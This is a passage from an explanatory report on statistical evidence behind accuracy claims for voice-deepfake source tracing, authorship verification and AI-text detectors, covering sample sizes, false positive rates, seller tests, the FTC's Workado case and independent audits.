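A better equal error rate may not help a strict user. The last column shows that an investigator who tolerates only 1% false accepts would still miss 89% of true matches on the demo pages, even with five clips on each side. The test sets also cover few generators. The demo pages have 604 clips, but their eight generators make only 28 different pairs. A third set of 200 clips from commercial systems has two generators, one from OpenAI and one from Microsoft, so its 24% equal error rate comes from a single pair.

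Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2025), in *Advancing Zero-Shot Open-Set Speech Deepfake Source Tracing*, averaged 1, 10, 100, 400, 1,000 or all available clips into one "fingerprint" per generator. Using more clips consistently lowered the equal error rate. Fingerprints from larger sets of clips grouped by generator, unlike those from a single clip.

With every clip enrolled, the equal error rate was 29.9% for telling five enrolled generators apart and 16.4% when the non-matching clips came from unenrolled generators. Training a small classifier on the enrolled clips, instead of comparing similarities, cut the first rate to 13.1% but raised the second to 21.6%. The error was still large even with thousands of enrolled clips, and it came from the encoder and the comparison method.

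*Source Verification for Speech Deepfakes* (Negroni, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) also uses five reference clips, in this case per generator, and scores a test clip by its highest similarity to any of them. The researchers chose five after an experiment they left out for brevity, so readers can't tell whether three would have done as well or 50 much better. With five clips throughout, their best encoder had an equal error rate of 4.8% on unseen generators from the collection that supplied its training data, 8.7% on a second collection and 25.5% on a third. MP3 compression raised the average over the three from 13.0% to 23.4%, and software that cleans up speech raised it to 40.6%.

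Enrolled clips can also match a new clip because of its voice rather than its generator. Negroni and colleagues trained one encoder on generators that all imitate the same voice and another on generators with many voices. The many-voice encoder did better on most test sets but worse where all the test generators shared one voice, with an equal error rate of 31.6% against 28.0%. The researchers suspect it had partly learned to recognize speakers. An investigator whose five known clips all use one voice might therefore mistake a matching voice for a matching generator.

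### What three old essays can establish

The same questions apply to text, as with the university's three supervised essays per student. Researchers use the term "authorship verification" for deciding whether two texts have the same author.

*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) tested an existing authorship encoder on posts by 50 bloggers, averaging about 200 words each. Comparing one post with one other gave an AUC of 0.76 for telling the same author from a different one. Combining five posts on each side raised it to 0.96. If the scores are roughly normal, a university that tolerates rejecting 1% of genuine work would catch about 9% of texts by someone else with single posts and 56% with five on each side. It would rarely have five suspect essays to combine, so the rate for one suspect essay compared with five genuine ones should fall somewhere in between.

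Those bloggers wrote in one genre and over a few years. In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) studied several genres over a longer period. They made more than 150,000 pairs of texts from reviews, forum posts and stories written between 2004 and 2025 on a German fan fiction site. They scored programs by F1, which combines the share of "same author" verdicts that are right with the share of same-author pairs that the program finds.

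The best program, a language model trained for the task, scored 0.90 on pairs of reviews written less than a year apart and 0.69 on pairs written nine to ten years apart. Much of the drop had already appeared after the first year. Each score rests on 446 pairs, so either could be off by 0.04 or 0.05, which is small compared with the drop of 0.21. If half the pairs have the same author, as in the benchmark's main sets, a program that labels every pair "same author" scores 0.67, almost as high as the best program's 0.69. Scores for stories and forum posts started lower and fell only about 0.08 over the decade.

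Genre matters about as much. A program trained on reviews scored 0.89 on pairs of reviews, while programs trained on stories or forum posts scored about 0.2 lower on the same pairs. When the researchers plotted each author's stylistic features, the points grouped by genre rather than by author. Between reviews and stories, just under half of the features varied less within one author than between authors. The same problem arises when a student with three lab reports on file hands in a poem. Training on a mixture of genres recovered some of the loss, with scores reaching 0.77 for pairs of one review and one forum post.

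Kiefer and colleagues also checked whether verification became harder after 2022, when writers could get help from AI, and found no consistent change. Their texts aren't labeled for AI use, and fan fiction writers tend to dislike AI, so the result is weak evidence about students.

Sawant measured something closer to the university's concern by having two open-weight language models imitate the bloggers. The main model's imitations had an average similarity of about 0.50 to the author they were imitating, lower than the 0.63 for posts by two different people and the 0.76 for posts by the same person. Text that the model wrote without any information about the author scored 0.48, almost the same.

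A low score could therefore reveal AI text, at least from these fairly small models. With five posts on each side, imitations fell 0.12 to 0.14 below the level for two strangers, but with only one post on each side, the gap shrank to between 0.03 and 0.05. It also isn't clear that the enrolled essays help much with detection, since the imitations are far from all human writing. The general detectors described earlier test for that distance without any enrolled samples.

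Three old essays are safer to use as evidence that a student wrote a new essay than as evidence that the student didn't. If the new essay closely matches old ones in the same genre from the same year, that is some evidence that the student wrote it. A poor match could be due to AI, a ghostwriter, a new subject or changes in the student's writing over two years, and three essays aren't enough to tell which.

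### More people on file, more false matches

So far, more enrolled samples have helped, or at least could have with a fresh threshold. Every stored item is also another chance for a wrong match. Let *p* be the probability that a non-matching item crosses the threshold against one stored item, and *B* the number of stored items. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match follows the formula for a test's power:

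1 − (1 − *p*)ᴮ

*B* can be one person's enrolled samples, as with the highest-similarity rule, or the number of people on file when the system searches everyone.

| False accept rate per comparison (*p*) | *B* = 10 | *B* = 100 | *B* = 1,100 | *B* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10.4% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 67% | almost certain |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost certain | almost certain |

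The FIDO rules ask vendors to claim a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for a login that checks one person. At that rate, a system that searches 1,100 people falsely matches one stranger in ten.

Kato's study, from July 2026, had a file of about that size for spotting cloned voices. It held roughly 1,100 Japanese voice actors who work through agencies, each represented by the average of eight clips of three to four seconds. Another 65 freelance actors were not on file, so any match for them was false. With the threshold set at the equal error rate for genuine recordings, the encoder trained on Japanese voice actors matched 17.5% of 756 genuine freelancer clips to someone on file, and the English-trained encoder matched 48.9%.

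Clones of the freelancers gave similar results, with false matches for 14% to 18% of clips under the first encoder and 46% to 54% under the second. The crowded file therefore caused most of the false matches, and cloning added little. Kato also generated 60 voices from written descriptions, without modeling them on real people. Seven of them (11.7%) matched an enrolled actor under the Japanese encoder and ten (16.7%) under the English one, but none matched under both.

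These rates are based on only 65 people. For one set of clones with a rate of 17.9%, Kato's 95% interval, calculated by resampling speakers, is 12% to 24%.

The formula fits these results badly because the false matches cluster. With the English-trained encoder, each genuine clip of a freelancer matched 3.9 enrolled actors on average, a false accept rate of about 0.35% per comparison. If the comparisons were independent, 98% of the clips would have matched at least one actor. Only 48.9% did, and those clips matched about eight actors each. When errors cluster like this, the formula overstates the chance of at least one false match at a given *p*. That chance still rises as the file grows, but it can never exceed *B* times *p*.

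Having more people in the reference set also makes it harder to name the right one. When the program searched 100 actors, it named the wrong one for 1.0% of clips with the Japanese encoder and 7.0% with the English one. With about 1,100 actors, the error rates were about 2.5% and 14%.

The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false match at 1% across 1,100 independent comparisons, each comparison needs a false accept rate of about 1 in 110,000. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of that rate takes about 330,000 independent trials without a false accept.

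A stricter threshold also lets more clones through. At the original threshold, the English-trained encoder linked 68% of one program's clones of enrolled actors to the right actor and 19% to a wrong one. When Kato tightened the threshold until wrong accusations fell to 0.3%, that encoder linked only 14% to the right actor. The Japanese encoder still linked 57% to the right actor, with no wrong accusations. Its results on another program's clones barely changed when Kato stored eight separate voice samples per actor instead of their average, using the highest-similarity rule and a new threshold.

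## How do sellers' own trials come to overstate accuracy?

Few buyers test a detector themselves, so most rely on the seller's figure. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell human from AI writing with 98% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, investigated the claim and took formal action in August 2025. Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges.

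### One student project behind both numbers

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's detector used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis, and Workado did not train or adjust it. The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries, and it promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing.

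The students tested their model on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and put the results online. Workado advertised the academic result, 98.3%. On non-academic text the best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts. Workado did not run its own tests on the kind of writing its customers submitted. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it attributed the 53% figure to independent testing. The students were independent of Workado, but their tests had produced both the 53% and the 98.3% figures.

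The FTC says only that the test sets were large, but the students' page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, gives their sizes as 3,000 research abstracts and 4,500 Wikipedia articles. The page lists 98.2% accuracy on abstracts for the model Workado used. Testing on 3,000 abstracts gives a 95% interval of 97.7% to 98.6%, so the test was large enough and the figure was about right for abstracts. If half the abstracts were human-written, the page's other figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 50 of those 1,500, or 3.3%, which a buyer could not have worked out from "98% accuracy" alone.

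The 53% is the share of AI texts that the model caught, although the FTC's announcement calls it an accuracy rate and quotes an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also flag half of the human texts. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones. The coin toss is therefore a fair comparison for a marketer who wants to know whether a detector will catch AI-written copy, but not for a student who fears a false accusation.

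### What the FTC asks for

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) bars Workado from making claims about how well an AI detector works unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The FTC defines this as tests, studies or other expert evidence that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, and that the profession generally accepts as yielding accurate results. The evidence must be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" for the claim, but the FTC sets no minimum number of texts.

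Workado must also keep the records needed to check a test, including the data and its sources, the steps taken to keep training and test data apart, why the data suits the expected use, and any statistical analysis. The FTC would probably have accepted the 3,000 abstracts as a large enough sample, but they don't suit the expected use because marketers don't submit abstracts.

The public may never see those records. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a provision that would require Workado to post a statement of its evidence on its web pages within a day of making a claim. The order Workado agreed to mentions this provision by title but does not contain it, and the FTC does not list it among the final terms. The order also binds only Workado, although the general law against deceptive claims covers every seller.

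### How careful tests go wrong

Workado cited a test on the wrong kind of writing. A seller that runs its own tests can still overstate its accuracy, often through choices that seem reasonable at the time.

Sellers often take their test texts from the same sources as their training texts. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) describes an example from Pangram. An early version of its detector did very well on Wikipedia articles held back from the training collection, but badly on articles that staff had gathered by hand. The human-written articles in the collection had oddly formatted pronunciation guides, and the detector had learned to look for them. The held-back articles had the same formatting, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

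Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human essays from sources in its training data and 4% of human essays from elsewhere. If 95% of the human essays in the test set come from the training sources, the measured false positive rate is about 0.3%. At a university where half the human essays come from elsewhere, the actual rate is about 2%.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the test scores has a similar effect when the sets are small. Suppose a seller tests ten genres with 50 human texts each and sets each genre's threshold just above the highest-scoring human text. The detector then flags none of the 500. If the seller had fixed the thresholds beforehand, that result would support an upper limit of 0.6% on the false positive rate. But a new human text has a 1 in 51 chance of outscoring the 50 in its genre, so the real rate averages about 2%.

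Large sellers also tune on their own archives. Turnitin (2024) says it chose its thresholds to keep the false positive rate for documents below 1%, and Emi writes that Pangram picks its threshold using millions of documents from its evaluation sets. Tuning one threshold on that many texts introduces negligible bias for new writing of the same kind.

The tester can also leave difficult items out of the count. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 human texts, 40 of them very short, and wrongly flags ten of the short texts and five of the others. Its false positive rate is 1.5% on all the texts but about 0.5% if the tester drops the short ones. The rate also depends on how the tester counts "Mixed" verdicts. If a detector calls four of 1,000 human texts AI-generated and another 20 "Mixed", its false positive rate is 2.4% if "Mixed" counts as an error and 0.4% if it doesn't.

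Turnitin does not score English documents with fewer than 300 words of prose. In July 2024 it also stopped showing scores of 1% to 19%, replacing them with an asterisk to avoid potential false positives, according to its change log, *AI writing detection model*. Its published false positive rate counts only human papers that score 20% or more. The rate matches what instructors see, so it isn't misleading in itself, but it does not cover a 200-word exam answer or a report that shows an asterisk.

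GPTZero's comparison with two competitors is an example of the "Mixed" problem. In *How AI Detection Benchmarking Works at GPTZero*, Tian, Cui and Adam report false positive rates of 0.9% for GPTZero and 8.2% each for Copyleaks and Originality.ai. They note that the competitors' rates include mixed documents that those detectors called wholly human or wholly AI, because the competitors classify mixed documents less well. The reported figures all fit a test of about 200 documents, in which GPTZero's 0.9% would be one error in 110. If so, its true rate could be as high as 5%.

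A seller with several test sets can also choose which result to advertise. If a detector with an actual false positive rate of 1% is tested on five sets of 200 human texts, each set has a 13% chance of producing no false flags, so there is a 51% chance that at least one set produces none. If the seller quoted only that set, the advertised rate would be 0%. Workado had the students' results for three kinds of text and quoted the best one.

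### When a seller tests its rivals

Sellers can also skew comparisons with competitors, because they know their own products' mistakes best. Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag ten of 1,000 human texts, with no overlap. The seller of one rereads its own ten, decides that six might be AI-written, and removes them from the test. Its detector's false positive rate falls to 0.4%, while the competitor's stays at about 1%. Each removal may be justified, but the seller has not checked the competitor's ten.

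Barlow and Napier, in *GPTZero vs Copyleaks vs Originality*, tested the three detectors on 3,000 texts, half of them human. They report false positive rates of 0.24% for GPTZero (their own company's product), 5.26% for Copyleaks and 4.79% for Originality.ai. The number of human texts cannot have been exactly 1,500, since three errors would then be 0.20% and four would be 0.27%. GPTZero's figure still rests on a handful of errors, and its true rate could be as high as about 0.7%.

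After Jabarian and Imas released their audit, GPTZero rescored the detectors on the same 1,992 human passages and gave Originality.ai a false positive rate of 0.11%, about a fortieth of the 4.79% in its earlier comparison. Both figures may be right, because the two comparisons used different collections of human writing. Someone could therefore make Originality.ai look good or bad by choosing which figure to cite.

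GPTZero notes that the rescoring processed only 6,879 of 9,960 predictions for Originality.ai. But the error counts and percentages it gives for that detector fit about 9,100 texts, so it is unclear which texts they describe.

GPTZero had a higher false positive rate when a competitor tested it. Emi reports that Pangram measured the rate at 2.01% on hand-checked human texts. Pangram's sets of this type hold about 1,000 texts each. If this one did too, GPTZero made about 20 errors, and the plausible range for its rate is 1.2% to 3.1%, which is above Barlow and Napier's 0.24%.

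Some comparisons use different texts for each detector. Emi compares Pangram's false positive rate of 0.004% on academic essays with the 0.51% that Turnitin published for its own collection, and concludes that a university with 100,000 papers a year would get four false flags from Pangram and about 500 from Turnitin. Emi explains that running Pangram's full tests on competitors would cost too much. The difference is probably too large to come from the essays alone, but these figures don't show how much of it does.

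### When the product changes after the test

A test's results apply to the version of the detector that was tested. Turnitin's first version, from April 2023, caught 39.7% of 7,610 documents written with GPT-4. The second, from December 2023, caught 76.8%, and the false positive rate on old student papers fell from 0.70% to 0.51%. Anyone quoting the first version's results in 2024 would have understated the product's accuracy.

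A detector can also get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose a seller finds two false flags in 1,000 human texts, then updates the detector to catch more AI writing, and the actual false positive rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. If the seller repeats the test, it has a 24% chance of finding two or fewer false flags and reporting that nothing got worse.

Turnitin has updated its English detector several times since it published the 0.51% figure. It added detection of tools that disguise AI text in August 2025, changed the detector to catch more AI text in October 2025 and February 2026, and introduced a new model architecture in October 2026. Old reports keep their scores unless someone resubmits the document. GPTZero updates its model every month. Epoch AI kept to specific versions of the detectors it tested in June 2026 because makers can change them without notice.

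Jabarian and Imas's audit put GPTZero's rate of wrong flags at 0.71%, or about 14 errors. GPTZero objected that this figure came from the wrong output of its software, an average over sentences instead of a verdict on the whole document. It rescored the audit and reported one error, but it had switched both to the whole-document verdict and to a December 2025 version of its model. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

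### What five sellers publish

The table gives the main false positive rates that four of the sellers publish. Each company tested its own product. The fifth column gives the 95% range of true rates consistent with each result, assuming the texts are independent.

| Seller and test | Published rate | Human texts | Kind of text | True rates that fit | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin, August 2024 | 0.51% | 719,877 | Student papers from before 2019 | 0.49% to 0.53% | Rates by subject or length |
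| Turnitin, August 2024 | 0.86% for English learners, 0.87% for native speakers | About 9,000 in all | Essays from three research collections | 0.7% to 1.1% for both groups together | Number in each group |
| Pangram, March 2025 | 0.004% | Somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million | Academic essays | Cannot be calculated | Size of this set |
| GPTZero, against two competitors | 0.24% | About 1,500 | Essays, papers, news, blogs, fiction | Up to about 0.7% | Rates by kind of text |
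| GPTZero, rescoring the audit | 0.05% | 1,992 | Reviews, blogs, news, novels | Up to 0.28% | Effect of the newer version |
| Winston AI, newer model | 0.03% | Part of 10,000 | Varied English writing | Up to 0.1% or 0.2% | Number of human texts |
| Winston AI, older model | 0.50% | 5,000 | Eleven kinds, from before 2021 | 0.3% to 0.7% | Number of each kind |

Turnitin still promises a false positive rate below 1% for its current detector, and says it tests each new version on more than 700,000 papers from before ChatGPT. A test that large could support a far stricter claim. If the detector made no errors on 719,877 independent papers, the upper limit on its false positive rate would be about 1 in 240,000. The company has enough data, so its promise is loose because the detector makes errors.

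The missing sizes matter less for Pangram's rates above zero, because each implies a minimum number of texts. A rate that rounds to 0.004% requires at least 22,000 essays, since one error in fewer would give a higher rate. Emi's rate of 0.0004% for US business reviews requires at least 220,000. Pangram's rates of 0.0% for political speeches, film scripts, congressional transcripts and code documentation are harder to judge, because they don't imply a minimum. Zero errors in 10,000 texts would support an upper limit of 0.03% on the true rate, while zero errors in 100 would support a limit of only 3%.

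The same arithmetic shows how few errors lie behind the smallest figure from Winston AI, a detector company whose newer model appears in the table. Winston AI's *False Positive Rates & Human-Writing Accuracy* gives a rate of 0.03% from a test of 10,000 texts, human and AI together. An even split would imply one and a half errors, so the split must have been uneven, and the rate must come from one, two or three wrongly flagged texts. The older model's 0.50% is better supported, with 25 errors in 5,000 texts. Its rate ranged from 0% on six kinds of writing, including essays and theses, to 1.95% on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. If the 11 kinds were equally common, each 0% rate comes from about 450 texts and is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.7%. To its credit, Winston AI warns readers not to apply its figures to non-native writers or to other languages.

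Emi quotes a claimed false positive rate of 0.2% for Copyleaks. To support a rate below that at 95% confidence, Copyleaks would need to test about 1,500 human texts without a false flag. Its data science and quality assurance teams test the detector separately, each with its own data, and keep test texts out of training. This protects against one team tuning the detector to the other's test, but it would not help if both teams collected the same kinds of writing.

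### What only the sellers can measure

Sellers have a good argument for running their own tests, because few outsiders have enough human texts to measure a very low false positive rate. By the rule of 30, measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 30% takes about 300,000 human texts. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 72 of the 719,877 papers in Turnitin's archive, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%. The FIDO Alliance's program also relies on vendors' own data for the strictest claims.

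Some sellers also make checking easier. Turnitin refuses to publish an "accuracy" figure because it argues that people can easily manipulate the figure by changing the mix of human and AI texts in a test. In *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, Adam and Cui offer their raw predictions to researchers who want to reproduce GPTZero's results. But Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reported that Turnitin declined to make its service available for testing.

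Low published false positive rates have sometimes held up in outside tests. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught AI text when they capped false positives at 0.5%, while the other detectors caught much less. Turnitin cites three outside comparisons in which its detector produced no false positives. These results make the sellers' claims more believable, but outside tests are usually too small to confirm the lowest claimed rates. A detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human passages has an 82% chance of flagging none in a test of 1,992, and one that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 still has a 14% chance.

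A huge sample of one kind of writing is weak evidence about other kinds, though, as Turnitin's own figures show. In 2023 Turnitin backed its promise of a false positive rate below 1% with a test on 800,000 archived documents from before GPT. On the roughly 9,000 essays by English learners and native speakers, that first version of the detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of the learners' essays and 1.30% of the native speakers'. Together those rates are too far above 1% to be chance, if the essays are independent. Testing another 800,000 papers from the archive would not have revealed the problem. The second version had lower false positive rates on both collections, but its rate on the essays was still about 1.7 times its rate on the archive.

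Pangram's rates vary far more, from 0.0004% on business reviews to 0.23% on recipes. The recipe rate is 23 times the overall rate of 1 in 10,000 that Emi gives. Emi attributes the high rates on recipes and poems to short texts, incomplete sentences and a shortage of examples online. Emi also doubts that more samples are always better, because nobody can read through a very large collection to find its quirks. Pangram therefore tests on both large sets and smaller ones that its staff have read.

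Like the average over a calibration set, the average over an archive can hide a group that the detector wrongly flags more often. Suppose 90% of a university's students write like the authors in Turnitin's archive and are wrongly flagged 0.5% of the time, while the other 10% write differently and are wrongly flagged 5% of the time. The overall rate is 0.95%, which still meets the promise of "under 1%", but the smaller group receives more than half of the false flags.

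Sellers can also make claims that go beyond their tests. Dimashki, in *AI writing detection*, repeats Turnitin's rate of less than 1% when announcing detection for Arabic, but gives no test size or rate for Arabic documents. Turnitin uses different models for different languages, so its results on English papers aren't evidence of the Arabic model's accuracy.

The sellers' largest test sets also predate ChatGPT, so they contain nothing that students have written since. Students may now pick up phrases from the AI text they read, or use grammar software more heavily, but tests on an archive from before 2019 cannot show whether detectors flag their essays more often as a result. Tests on essays that students write under supervision this year could show this, but a university may have only a few hundred of them.

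## What changed when independent tests grew larger?

Small tests can also make detectors look worse than they are, and people may keep citing the results after the products have changed. Two independent studies from 2023 did much to damage detectors' reputation. One relied on 91 essays by non-native English speakers and the other on 18 documents written by the researchers themselves, and papers still cite both in 2026.

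### Ninety-one essays from one forum

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of them as AI-generated, or 61.3% in the journal version. At least one detector flagged 89 of the essays, and all seven flagged the same 18. The same detectors wrongly flagged an average of 5.2% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

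Seven detectors each judged 91 essays, giving 637 verdicts, about 390 of them wrong. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% range for the average would be 57% to 65%. But the detectors judged the same essays, and most of them used the same old language model, GPT-2, so they probably shared many mistakes. If all seven had always agreed, there would be only 91 independent observations and the range would be 51% to 71%. They often disagreed, so the right range is somewhere in between. Counting each essay once, the 95% range for the share of such essays that at least one detector would flag is 92% to 99.7%.

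The sample was large enough for the main finding, because showing that an error rate is high takes far fewer texts than showing that it is low. A detector with a true error rate of 1% would have less than a one in ten million chance of flagging ten or more of 91 independent essays.

The study is weaker evidence about the cause. The TOEFL candidates and American eighth-graders differed in age and task as well as native language. More essays from the same forum would have narrowed the ranges without showing how Brazilian or Polish students fare. Liang and colleagues suspected that plain vocabulary was triggering the detectors, so they had ChatGPT enrich the word choices in the TOEFL essays, and the average false positive rate fell to 11.8%. Help from an AI should make an essay look more machine-made, so the drop is good evidence that the detectors were reacting to vocabulary. When ChatGPT simplified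 the eighth-graders' essays, the rate rose to 56.7%, but this result is harder to interpret because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays, so the flags were not clearly wrong.

Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study with relatively small samples, and warned that detectors built on newer models might behave differently.

### Eighteen documents and 14 tools

Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, tested 14 tools on 54 documents. Nine researchers each prepared six documents. They each wrote one in English and one in another language, then translated the second into English with Google Translate or DeepL. They generated the other four with ChatGPT and disguised two of those, one by hand and one with a paraphrasing program. Only 18 documents therefore had human authors, and nine of those were machine-translated.

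Eight of the tools flagged none of the 18, which is consistent with a true false positive rate as high as 15%. A single false flag gives a rate of 5.6%, so the test could not produce a result between zero and 5.6%. If all 14 tools had a true rate of 1%, two or three of them would probably have scored 5.6% or higher.

GPTZero did worst, with nine false flags, a rate of 50% (range 26% to 74%). Six were on translated documents. GPTZero also flagged three of the nine documents that the researchers wrote in English, while the other 13 tools flagged none of those. GPTZero could return three verdicts at the time, and the paper's scores imply that all nine errors were the middle one, "may include parts written by AI". That verdict is arguably right for a document that DeepL had translated into English.

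The finding that no tool reached 80% accuracy is due in large part to the mix of documents. Turnitin came first with 41 of 54 correct, or 76%, with a range of 62% to 87%. It was right about all 18 human documents, 17 of the 18 undisguised ChatGPT texts and six of the 18 disguised ones. Without the disguised texts, its accuracy would have been 97%. Under one of the paper's other two scoring methods, it scored 81% on the full set. The tool from Content at Scale, the company that became Workado, made no errors on human documents because it flagged none of the 54 documents, 36 of which were AI texts.

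Papers still cite these results, although the products tested are no longer current. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), a November paper on university policy, cites the 50% and the 61.3% as evidence that detection tools do not work reliably. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, reports a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers in six experiments, against 3.2% for native speakers. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation. That ratio applies to the detectors in those experiments, but a student's risk depends on the detector their university uses now.

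### What 1,992 passages can confirm

The University of Chicago audit by Jabarian and Imas used more than 100 times as many human texts as Weber-Wulff and colleagues did. The human passages all predate 2020, and half are excerpts from old novels. The table gives the false positive rate for each kind of writing at each commercial detector's best threshold. The third column shows how high the true rate could be if a test produced no false positives.

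| Human passages | Number | Limit if none flagged | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0% | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| News articles | 300 | 1.0% | 0.08% | 0.26% | 1.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Blog posts | 200 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Résumés | 192 | 1.5% | 0% | 0.13% | 0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 3.0% | 0.75% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

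Some of these rates amount to less than one passage, such as 0.75% of 100 reviews. They are apparently averages over several thresholds.

Jabarian and Imas suggest 0.5% as a strict policy cap on false positives. Supporting the claim that a detector meets this cap takes at least 598 human passages, even if none are falsely flagged. The full sample is large enough to support the claim with up to four false flags. Pangram made two at the loose threshold of 0.1, so it passes. Only the novels have enough passages to test the cap on their own. A detector that flagged none of the 100 restaurant reviews could still have a false positive rate six times the cap.

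The smallest samples are in a separate test on passages under 50 words. Chicago Booth, the researchers' business school, says the commercial detectors were less accurate on these passages. The error rates for short news texts are all multiples of one ninth, so there were probably nine human-written texts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of them as AI-generated, which is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to 28%.

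When Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to meet that cap on these same 1,992 passages, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of the passages from any of the four AI models, while OriginalityAI missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of them because it gave about 14 human passages its highest possible score. The cap allows only nine human passages to be flagged, so only a threshold that flagged nothing could meet it. With a 1% cap, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9%.

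The difference between a useful product and a useless one was thus about five passages. A detector whose true error rate is exactly 0.5% would make 14 or more errors in such a test about 13% of the time. The passages also served as the calibration set, so by the Beta formula, Pangram's true error rate at the 0.5% cap could be anywhere from about 0.24% to 0.86%. GPTZero disputes the scores that the audit used.

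GPTZero appears in several of the independent tests, so its results show how the picture changed.

| Test | Human texts | Flagged | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber-Wulff and colleagues, 2023, written in English | 9 | 3 | 7% to 70% |
| Weber-Wulff and colleagues, 2023, machine-translated | 9 | 6 | 30% to 93% |
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | 1,992 | about 14 | 0.4% to 1.2% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 495 | 0 | up to 0.6% |

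The ranges for 2023 and 2025 don't overlap, so chance alone cannot explain the fall. GPTZero had updated its detector many times, the texts were of different kinds, and the testers counted verdicts differently. The larger samples made the later rates more precise, but they don't show how much each change contributed to the fall.

The larger tests do not overturn the finding about non-native writers, because Jabarian and Imas did not test those writers as a separate group and Epoch AI divided its human passages by genre. Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* cites the Chicago audit as a sign of progress in detection, which is fair for the kinds of writing in the table.

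### When 135,389 documents are not enough

The largest of these studies produced the widest spread of results. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents from Wordvice, an English editing company that employs one of the three researchers. Each pair is a text by a non-native speaker and the same text after correction by a professional editor. For the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, false positive rates on the unedited texts ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%.

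With so many documents, chance would move a measured rate of 20% by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but much of the spread in rates comes from the cut-offs. The detectors produce scores on different scales, so Park and colleagues converted each score to a number between 0 and 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. For the log-likelihood detector, 0.5 corresponds to an average log-likelihood of −5 per token. Janga and Zhan's similar detector needed a threshold of −2.77 for a 5% false positive rate. A cut-off of −5 flags almost all human writing, and it flagged 99.8% of it in Park and colleagues' study.

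Binoculars produced the 0.0% rate. Its cut-off was a ratio of 1.0, and its average score on these texts works out at about 0.9. Binoculars normally treats a *low* ratio as a sign of AI writing, so a rule that flags high ratios would probably catch almost no AI text either. The study could not reveal such a problem because it included no AI texts. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the rates depend on the cut-offs. Their tables also give different results for what should be the same documents. The detector RADAR has a false positive rate of 88.3% in one table and 75.8% in another, a gap that chance cannot explain at this sample size.

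Comparing the original and edited versions of each document is more informative than comparing different groups of writers, as earlier studies did, because those groups also differed in topic and skill. Editing changes a document's style but not its author or content. After editing, the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while that of another, LastDE+, rose from 19.9% to 27.3%. Heavier editing generally produced larger shifts, but the amount of editing explains at most 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes. If native speakers' prose resembles edited prose, MAGE would seem biased against non-native writers and LastDE+ biased in their favor. The study has no texts by native speakers, however, so its data cannot show the gap between the two groups directly.

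The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports similarly varied results from a test by an American writers' organization, in which other detectors failed on every text.

### Random error and bias

The difference between a measured rate and the rate that a buyer wants to know has two parts. Random error comes from which texts happened to be in the test, and it shrinks as the test grows. Bias comes from testing the wrong kind of text or using the wrong cut-off, and it stays the same however many texts there are. For a test with *n* independent texts and a true rate of *p* on texts of that kind,

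average squared error = bias² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 3% of the essays at a university, but only 1% of the news articles that a tester uses instead.

| Test | Bias (points) | Random error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 news articles | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 news articles | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 of the university's essays | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
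| 1,000 of the university's essays | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A test on 100 relevant essays gives a better estimate than one on 10,000 news articles. The larger test is also more misleading, because its confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.2% excludes the rate the university needs to know.

### A sample for each group

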